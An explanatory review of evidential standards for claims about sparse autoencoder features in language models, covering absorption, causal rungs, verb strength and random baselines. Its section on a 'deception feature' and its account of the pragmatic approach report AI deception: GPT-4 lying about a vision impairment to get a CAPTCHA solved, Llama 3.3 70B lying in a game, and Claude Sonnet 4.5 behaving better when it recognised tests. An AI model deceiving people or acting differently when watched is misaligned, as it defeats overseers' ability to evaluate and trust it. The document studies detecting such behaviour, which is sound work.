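# Evidential standards for claims about sparse autoencoder features and for comparing them across models

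## What a sparse autoencoder is and what counts as a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. One part may respond to French text and another to words that begin with S. Researchers often call these parts the model's features and use them to draw conclusions about what a model represents or how two models differ. Whether those conclusions hold depends on what an SAE computes and what "feature" refers to.

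### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token at each layer. These numbers are the model's activations. An SAE takes the activations from one place in the model as its input. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, which carry information between tokens; the output of the MLP block, which transforms each token's vector separately; and the residual stream, the running sum that every block adds its output to.

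Individual coordinates of a network's activation vectors, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is roughly a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of others.

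This can still work if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the reading is t along its own direction and −t/2 along each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and no procedure can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

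A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45° from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions don't overlap. In a trained model, the features and their directions are unknown, and researchers measure how many features a layer can hold in several different ways.

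### From activation to reconstruction

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions from activations alone. It has more units than the activation vector has coordinates, and each unit is called a latent. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here x is the activation vector, E is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z holds one activation per latent. A latent whose value is above zero is active, or "fires". The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

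x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction that one latent writes, and the latent's activation sets how much of it goes into the sum. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent activations and multiplies the total by a constant λ, which pushes most activations to zero. It also pushes down the ones that remain, so an L1-trained SAE tends to underestimate how strongly its latents are present. The TopK rule avoids this. It keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty:

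z = TopK(E(x − c)), with loss ‖x − x̂‖²

Lieberum and colleagues use a third rule, JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the penalty counts the active latents instead of summing their activations. None of these objectives has a term for whether a person can interpret a latent or for what the model does with x afterwards.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let x = (3, 0.2, 2), and let an SAE have four latents with the directions

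- latent 1: (1, 0, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 1, 0)
- latent 3: (0, 0, 1)
- latent 4: (0, 0.8, −0.6)

In this example, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. (Gao and colleagues start training from that arrangement, and the two sets of directions then diverge.) The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 3, 0.2, 2 and −1.04. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first and third values, so z = (3, 0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2). The reconstruction error is the remainder, (0, 0.2, 0), which has a squared size of 0.04.

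Under the L1 loss with λ = 0.1, the same code has a loss of 0.04 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.54. Lowering both active values by 0.05 raises the reconstruction error to 0.045 but reduces the total loss to 0.535, which is why the L1 penalty causes the shrinkage just described.

A different SAE might have a latent with the direction (0.83, 0, 0.55), which is (3, 0, 2) scaled to length one. It would produce the same reconstruction with that latent alone, active at about 3.61. It uses fewer active latents and its L1 penalty is smaller, so its loss is lower on this input. We can't tell from the loss whether the model itself represents one thing here or two.

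### Latents and features

It helps to distinguish latents from features. A latent is a learned part of the SAE, with an encoder row that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the SAE's reconstruction. A feature is a property of the model's own representation or behaviour. A latent may capture a feature, part of one, a mixture of several, or none.

Researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. Lieberum and colleagues chose "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the features researchers suppose the model has, and they note that earlier work used "feature" for both. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes the same distinction. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown patterns, instead defines a feature as the activation of a single latent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026)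 notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features the model uses in its computation, and it follows that usage in naming its circuits.

Latents and features need to be distinguished because claims about them require different evidence. Suppose a latent fires on legal text. If we say that the model has a legal-text feature, we infer that the direction reflects the model's own organisation and did not arise from the sparsity rule, the width of the SAE or the training data. If we say that the model *uses* this feature, we also infer something about its later computation. Using one word for both the latent and the feature hides these inferences, so readers don't think to ask for the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that researchers often claim an SAE has found a unique set of concepts when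 the evidence supports only a sparse basis that reconstructs the training data well.

The inference can fail even under good conditions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, so the linear picture held by construction. They trained several kinds of SAE on these activations, and none recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of its latents, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations comparatively poorly. Real models may be organised quite differently, but the result shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that latents are features. SAEs that differ only in their random seed can also learn different latents.

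The number of latents is therefore not the number of features. The Gemma Scope release contains more than 30 million latents, but Lieberum and colleagues say that many of them probably overlap.

### Labels, ablation and steering

After training, a latent has an index but no label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe the standard way to label it. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and record where the latent fires. They show a second language model some of the texts that activate the latent, often the ones that activate it most, and ask for a short summary, which becomes the label. To score the label, they give it to a language model, which predicts how strongly the latent fires on a given token (simulation), whether it fires anywhere in a passage (detection), or whether it fires on a highlighted token (fuzzing).

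The label is thus distinct from both the latent and the feature, and it can be wrong even when the latent behaves regularly. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every instance of "stop" scored well because the scoring method gave much weight to the cases a label catches and little to those it wrongly includes. They expect this failure to get worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific. People can also recognise a latent's pattern without a label. Paulo and Belrose showed people four passages that activated a latent and one that did not. Over 56 latents, people picked out the odd one 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

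Labelling only observes. Two other procedures change the model's activations and look at what follows.

Ablation removes a latent's contribution. Researchers set the latent's activation to zero, usually keeping the reconstruction error so that nothing else changes, and run the rest of the model. In the example above, ablating latent 3 subtracts 2 × (0, 0, 1) from x and leaves (3, 0.2, 0). Researchers then measure the change in a chosen output, such as the model's score for the correct answer minus its average score for the wrong ones.

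Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation vector, whether or not the latent was active. Adding 5 × (0, 0.8, −0.6) to x gives (3, 4.2, −1). If the SAE encodes this new vector, TopK selects latents 2 and 4. Steering along the direction of latent 4 has therefore also switched on latent 2 and switched off latents 1 and 3, because the directions overlap and TopK keeps only two latents. A change in the output under steering reflects all of these changes together.

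### Splitting and absorption

Two well-documented patterns show how latents can fail to match the concepts people read into them. Examples of both come from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which studied how SAEs for Gemma 2 2B handle the first letter of a word.

Splitting occurs when one latent in an SAE's dictionary (its full set of latents) corresponds to several narrower latents in another dictionary. For example, Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary with separate latents for words that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", where a single latent might have covered both. They do not consider this a fault in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and the finer division may be useful.

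Finer latents do not necessarily give a finer view of the model, because splitting a feature can lower the loss even when the feature has no real subdivisions. Shi and colleagues report a construction by Makelov and co-workers in which the data contain exactly two features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalty strengths.

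Absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific latent has taken over its role, is harder to notice. One SAE had a latent that looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not fire on "short". A second latent, specific to that word, fired instead, and its direction contained a component for "starts with S". That component was about a fifth as prominent as in the general latent, but the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so the model received a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating the second latent on this token had by far the largest effect on the spelling task. After Chanin and colleagues removed its first-letter component, ablating the rest no longer had a significant effect.

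This happens because of the sparsity rule. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. The activation on the word "short" is then w₁ + w₂. A dictionary that matches the features needs two active latents, each at 1, so its L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary whose second latent points along w₁ + w₂ reconstructs the vector equally well with only that latent active, at about 1.41. The first latent can still detect other S-words if its encoder row is w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 for them and 0 for "short".

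Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. Superposition was not the cause, because the features were perpendicular. The team also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, but they looked only at first-letter features, so it is unclear how common absorption is for other concepts.

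### Estimand and estimator

To answer the question of how common absorption is, researchers need an estimand and an estimator. Joshi and colleagues use "estimand" for the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. An estimator is a procedure that approximates this quantity from data.

For absorption, the estimand might be the share of S-words, in a stated body of text, on which another latent has taken over from the "starts with S" latent. To estimate it, Chanin and colleagues first train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations. From the words the probe gets right, they select those on which none of the letter's main latents fires. They then ablate the active latents and count a case of absorption if one of them has a much larger effect than any other and its direction is similar enough to the probe's. The absorption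 rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

An estimate can differ from the quantity it is meant to measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the statistical notion of bias, which is whether an estimator is right on average. Chanin and colleagues expect their estimator of the absorption rate to give values that are too low, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent fires weakly. The estimator stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. An absorption rate of zero in those layers would therefore not be evidence about the SAE.

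A word such as "feature" can also stand for different estimands, the quantities a study tries to estimate. Joshi and colleagues contrast how well a concept can be read from the activations with how much the output changes when someone alters the concept's representation. Good evidence about the first quantity is not evidence about the second.

Papers that rely on SAEs make five kinds of claim for which the estimand matters. In typical wording they are:

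- "Latent 6510 is the model's feature for words that start with S."
- "The two dictionaries contain the same features."
- "This layer represents more than a million features."
- "Safety training created a refusal feature."
- "The smaller model inherited this feature from its teacher."

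## What a study of one feature can show

Saying that latent 6510 is the model's feature for words that start with S may mean that the latent fires on those words, that the model relies on it to spell them, or that nothing else in the model serves that purpose. One experiment can support the first claim without settling the other two. Two recent papers offer scales for distinguishing such claims.

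### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. Association is about whether two things go together when someone only observes them. Intervention is about what happens when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a single case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung.

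Their worked example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activations at one layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

On the rung of association, researchers record a layer's activations h for many prompts and find that h predicts refusal y, so p(y | h) differs from p(y). This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not yet show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects h and also affects refusal by another route.

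At the intervention rung, researchers replace a layer's activation h with a value h̃ they choose, run the rest of the model and count refusals. The notation is p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks an imposed value. If the count changes, they can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Editing a finished model also does not show what training caused.

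To answer a counterfactual question, researchers take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask which change to h would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that run, but to extend it to other prompts, they need a model of how the variables depend on one another.

Counterfactuals, the last rung, are difficult to establish when they are about concepts. Anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one vector replaced, but a claim such as "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused" does not specify which numbers to change or which to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims in interpretability are intervention results stated too strongly.

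### Why observing a latent does not show what editing it will do

Researchers usually score latents by how closely their activations follow some behaviour, then steer or ablate the highest-scoring ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that in general no score of this kind determines the effect of steering or ablating a latent, or even the sign of that effect.

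Correlations and probes on a set of prompts may not determine what steering will do. Suppose the third coordinate of the activation vector is zero on every prompt in a study. The output could be F(x) = x₁ or G(x) = x₁ + 5x₃, and every correlation and probe would come out the same because the two functions agree on every prompt. But adding 1 to the third coordinate leaves F unchanged and raises G by 5. If the coefficient in G were −5, the same edit would lower G by 5. More prompts help only if their activations vary in the direction of the edit.

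The proof allows the output to be any of a broad class of functions, so observation alone doesn't determine its slope. A researcher who has the model's weights can compute the slope as a gradient. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients with predictions from linear probes, which rely on observation, on four model-SAE pairs. When ablating a single latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe did worse than random guessing, probably in part because it read only the last token and so predicted no change when the latent fired elsewhere in the prompt.

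In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The team chose this example after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the percentages.

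### Identifiability

Evidence from the right rung can still fail to settle a question, so Joshi and colleagues add a second standard, identifiability. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, or a group of answers that count as the same. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them reveals no difference, and only testing them with a magnet does, so what someone can identify depends on what they can do to the object.

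The claim that an SAE's latents are the model's concepts would require every equally good solution to the training problem to contain the same latents, apart from their order and scale. Low reconstruction error and high sparsity do not guarantee this. Some methods do have a guarantee, such as the sparse shift autoencoders described by Joshi and colleagues, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown concepts and provably recover the concepts that vary. However, the method cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. The theory is useful because it specifies what data would settle the question, which here means pairs where only one of the two changes.

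### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The table sets each level beside the nearest of Pearl's rungs.

| Level | What the claim asserts | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a stated predictor that does not see them | Association |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | Association |
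| Identification | The method finds the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | None |
| Functional substitution | Putting the reconstruction in place of the activations preserves the model's behaviour | Intervention, on the whole dictionary |
| Causal deployment | Editing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Intervention |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts counterfactuals that nobody used to build it | Counterfactual |

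Both scales rank decoding as weaker evidence than editing, and on both, a claim about how the model works needs more than a successful edit. Shi and colleagues give identification its own level, whereas Joshi and colleagues require it on every rung. Causal deployment is also stricter than Pearl's second rung, where any change in the output counts as an intervention effect, because Shi and colleagues want the change to come through the claimed pathway.

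A study need not establish the levels in order. A decoder may recover a feature's values well while the feature's direction remains uncertain, and a reconstruction may preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing the computation behind it. Naming the level a result supports is therefore safer than saying that a feature has "more" or "less" evidence.

The two papers use "representation" differently. Shi and colleagues use it for the weakest claim, that the activations carry some information about the feature, while Joshi and colleagues place "represents" on the highest rung.

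### Taking apart "this is the model's deception feature"

A latent with the label "deception" attracts attention because people would like to use it to catch a model lying. Calling it *the model's deception feature* combines four premises:

- it fires on deception
- it does not fire on things that merely resemble deception
- the model uses it
- no other latent does the same job

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They grade the evidence for a label, such as "fires on deception", as weak if it consists only of selected passages that activate the latent, and as moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples.

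The test also has to cover different kinds of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes several. A model may make something up to reach a goal, as GPT-4 did when it told a person it had a vision impairment to get them to solve a CAPTCHA. It may leave out information that would hurt its position, agree with a user it "knows" to be wrong, or sound more or less certain than its internal state warrants. A latent might fire on invented facts but not on omissions. It might also fire on stories about liars but not when the model itself is lying, so the test should include examples of both.

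Absorption makes these gaps hard to see. *DECODE* (2026) points out that a latent with arbitrary exceptions still looks clean when someone examines it alone. To find the exceptions, researchers have to start from examples of the concept and check which ones the latent fails to activate on.

**It does not fire on near neighbours.** Fiction, role-play, honest mistakes, surprise parties and news reports about fraud all share vocabulary or situations with deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues call such cases hard negatives and require them for the strongest grade of evidence about a label. The choice of cases matters because a label is always relative to what it is contrasted with. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, honesty and formality may be impossible to tell apart if the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones. Separating the two requires honest informal texts and dishonest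 formal ones.

A latent labeled "deception" can fire mostly on other text even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose it fires on 90% of deceptive passages and 1% of the rest, and one passage in a thousand is deceptive. Out of a million passages, it fires on 900 deceptive ones and 9,990 others, so only about 8% of its firings are on deception. On a test set that was half deceptive, that figure would be about 99%.

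**The model uses it.** Testing this premise requires an intervention that changes only the latent. In the SAE example from the previous section, ablating latent 3 while keeping the reconstruction error left (3, 0.2, 0). Feeding the model the edited reconstruction instead would give (3, 0, 0), which also deletes the 0.2 that the SAE missed. If the output then changed, we couldn't tell which deletion caused it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error and comparing the result with edits of the same size in other directions.

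*The Secret Agenda* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it lied about which faction it belonged to. The researchers searched for latents whose automatic labels concerned deception, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned them down and up. The model kept lying. The paper suggests that the labels may be wrong or that the SAE may not capture the mechanism behind the lies. Other latents might also have compensated, or the edits might have been too weak. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these latents don't control lying in this game, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them at all.

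A successful edit can mislead as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and co-workers, which a case with two coordinates can illustrate. Suppose the first coordinate follows a concept but nothing later in the model reads it. The second affects the output but is zero on every normal input. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). A researcher looks at the direction halfway between the two axes and gives B the component that A has along it. This adds (1, 1) to B's vector:

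(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Editing a feature's direction can change the output by activating a second coordinate, through a route the model never uses on a normal input. This can happen even when the direction follows the concept. Researchers therefore also need to check that the parts of the model that carry the effect are active without the edit.

**No other latent has the same effect.** Calling a latent "the model's deception feature" implies this, but ordinary ablation does not test it well. Suppose a model lies whenever latent A or latent B is active. When both are active, ablating only one does not stop the lying, so someone who tests one latent at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Their effect shows up only when both are ablated. If steering latent A makes the model lie, then A is sufficient under those conditions, but B may be sufficient too.

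Testing every combination of latents is not feasible. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs, and something outside the dictionary might be responsible for the behavior. Researchers who claim that a latent is unique should therefore name the alternatives they tried. An experiment can support a claim such as "Of the 40 latents most active on these prompts, only this one changed the answer when ablated."

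### How often the wording is too strong

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their methods. They extracted 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and assigned one rung to the method behind each claim and another to its language. For methods, probing is rung 1; ablation, patching and steering are rung 2; and necessity tests and proofs of uniqueness are rung 3. For language, "predicts" is rung 1, "mediates" is rung 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" are rung 3. If researchers train a probe and conclude that the model encodes a concept, their language is two rungs above their method.

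Of the 185 scorable claims, 41.1% had a gap of one rung and 12.4% had a gap of two, for a total of 53.5%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so a lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

The estimate depends heavily on how one codes the language. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of annotations, with some human oversight. When seven language models then classified the same claims from the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% (DeepSeek V3) to 66% (Mistral Large), with Opus 4.5 at 42%. Agreement on the rung of the language, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the team had set in advance. People checked the facts for 43 of the claims, but no human independently coded the full set.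 The papers were also not a random sample.

The codebook also conflicts with the checklist that the same paper offers to researchers. The codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, while the checklist classes "X encodes Y" as an association, so by the checklist's standard, someone who trains a probe and writes "encodes" has not overstated anything. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. Joshi and colleagues state that they measured how a reader *could* take the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their findings were correct. The pilot is good evidence that common verbs have no settled meaning in this field, but much weaker evidence for the figure of one half.

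### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state the assumptions that would let their evidence identify a cause. They list four assumptions for SAEs: the dictionary recovers the model's own directions, its features do not break down into simpler ones, each latent stands for a single concept, and the dictionary captures everything that matters causally.

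Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers, with one person doing the coding. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None ran a full test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three ran a partial version. In five papers, including all three in the SAE group, the researchers offered a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions. Lin and Liu's summary is that "validation is not identification". For example, a steering result shows that a latent's direction affects the output, but it can't show that this dictionary is the right way to divide up the activations.

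Two people then coded 30 papers. They again found that none had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in this way, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The coders in this larger audit saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would hardly ever mention that a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding no mention in 30 abstracts is weak evidence that the papers lack one. The evidence about full texts comes from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose by hand and do not present as representative of the field.

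Their proposal does not depend on the counts. They borrow it from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally say under what conditions the data would reveal it. A paper should:

1. state in the abstract whether its claim is causal or associational
2. name the strategy that identifies the cause
3. list the assumptions, with the reasons to believe them
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it
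5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails

For a deception latent, the list might include "ablating this latent does not activate a normally inactive pathway". The researchers could test this by comparing later activations with those on unedited prompts. If they found activity outside the normal range, they would withdraw the claim about the model's mechanism but keep the claim about the effect of the edit.

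Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones. They exempt papers that make no causal claim. Much applied work falls under that exemption, and some researchers think more of the field should fall under it.

### The pragmatic reply

Nanda and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for judging methods by what they help people do. They propose that researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal the researchers care about. By this standard, if a latent or direction helps on a well-chosen task, that success is the result, even if another direction would have helped equally or the one used is not a natural unit of the model.

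The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. For this audit, researchers needed only a direction that made the model behave less as if it were in a test, even if it was not the unique direction for evaluation awareness.

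This approach can produce quite unfavourable results for SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but says this taught it little about whether SAEs make activations interpretable. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would generalise better to new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. It concluded that SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also stressed that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in the Sonnet audit.

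Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a feature can be useful for control even if the account of its mechanism is wrong. The value of such a result depends on how it compares with simpler methods. They review a benchmark that tests whether an edit can set the language of a model's answer. A direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone, but it would be hard to recommend the SAE version for that task.

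Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real one, which depends on what the method has found in the model. Suppose that every lie in a test set comes with a remark about hiding something. A latent for lying and a latent for such remarks will get the same score, but the second will fail when the model lies without the remark. The score can't show which latent the method has found, because the two behave differently only on new data. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that fail when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

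Nanda and colleagues also see this danger. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching statements like "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception, so they tell researchers to test on other distributions. The DeepMind team and Joshi and colleagues both cite the poor performance of SAE classifiers on new data. The DeepMind team uses it to show why tasks are needed to expose a method's failures, while Joshi and colleagues use it to show that the training data did not determine which features would carry over.

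The remaining disagreement is over whether researchers can use theory to predict where a method will fail. They can when the theory's assumptions can be checked, as with the pairs of inputs in which sentiment and topic change together. In a large model, it is often unclear which concepts vary separately, so researchers need the test on new data anyway. The pragmatic view is right that a latent can be useful without anyone claiming it is unique. But "this latent detected lies on our benchmark" is a claim only about the benchmark, and anyone who wants to rely on the latent elsewhere has to defend a broader claim.

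Some readers of the DeepMind post objected for other reasons. One argued that choosing projects by their expected near-term impact steers people away from fundamental discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The team agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do. This dispute is about which research to do, so it doesn't change what evidence a given claim needs.

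### Matching the verb to the evidence

The table below uses "represents" strictly, to mean that the model itself distinguishes the property and uses it. Researchers who mean only that a probe can read the property can write "is decodable from". When the evidence for a verb is a score, that score also has to beat a random baseline's.

| Verb | What "the latent ___ deception" then claims | Evidence required |
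|---|---|---|
| correlates with | The latent's activation and deception go together in the data studied | Activations on labelled examples with and without deception |
| predicts | The latent's activation is informative about new cases | Accuracy on unseen examples, including near neighbours, compared with a simple method |
| changes | Editing the latent alters how often the model deceives | An intervention that keeps the reconstruction error, compared with equal-sized edits in other directions |
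| mediates | Some of the input's effect on deception passes through the latent | A change of input has less effect when the latent stays at its old value, and the edit opens no unusual pathway |
| represents | The latent captures a property that the model distinguishes and uses | All of the above, tests of named alternatives, and correct predictions about new interventions |

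## Chance baselines, repeat-run noise and margins

To interpret an average score of 0.87 for an SAE's labels, a reader needs the chance baseline, which is the score the same measure gives when the claimed structure is absent. The reader also needs the repeat-run noise, which is how much the score varies when someone repeats the same procedure on the same object, to tell whether 0.87 differs reliably from 0.85. Even a reliable difference may be too small to matter, so researchers also need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as no difference for their purpose.

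### SAEs with random parts

Guessing scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no test with equally many examples of each answer. This baseline is too low for an SAE, because the best latent is chosen from a large dictionary. If one random latent in 10,000 tracked a concept by chance, a dictionary of 73,728 latents would contain about seven that did, and a test that selects the best latent would probably find one.

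Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a more realistic baseline by training SAEs while keeping part of each one random:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent writes a random direction that training can't change. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
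- With a frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For interpretability, they scored labels by detection, with 100 passages per latent. For sparse probing, they picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept from other text, then tested how well it classified new examples. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values on a word such as "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while its other facts about Paris stayed the same.

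The trained SAEs scored 0.90 for interpretability (baseline 0.87), 0.72 for probing (baseline 0.69) and 0.72 for editing (baseline 0.73). The probing and editing baselines are different. The table gives averages over three seeds for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a batch of tokens together. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

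| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every metric. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

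The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A soft-frozen latent at its limit is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times whatever perpendicular direction training produces. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so if a latent reaches 0.6 with some feature, training has moved it well toward that feature. Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the perpendicular part to at most 0.31. Most of the score remained despite the much smaller movement, with editing falling from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

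An SAE with a frozen decoder can still do well at probing because its encoder can learn. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The interpretability and probing scores stayed the same, because those measures depend only on when latents fire, while the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights throughout, setting its threshold so that as many latents fired as in the trained SAE. It scored 0.74 on probing with five latents and 0.69 on interpretability, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for the trained SAE. Its editing score was again 0.29. Training clearly helps, but by much less than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

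### Trained SAEs on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead of the SAE. As their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, indicates, they applied SAEs to transformers (the type of network behind language models) that had not learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that SAEs find features even in models with no learned structure. The 2026 version is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

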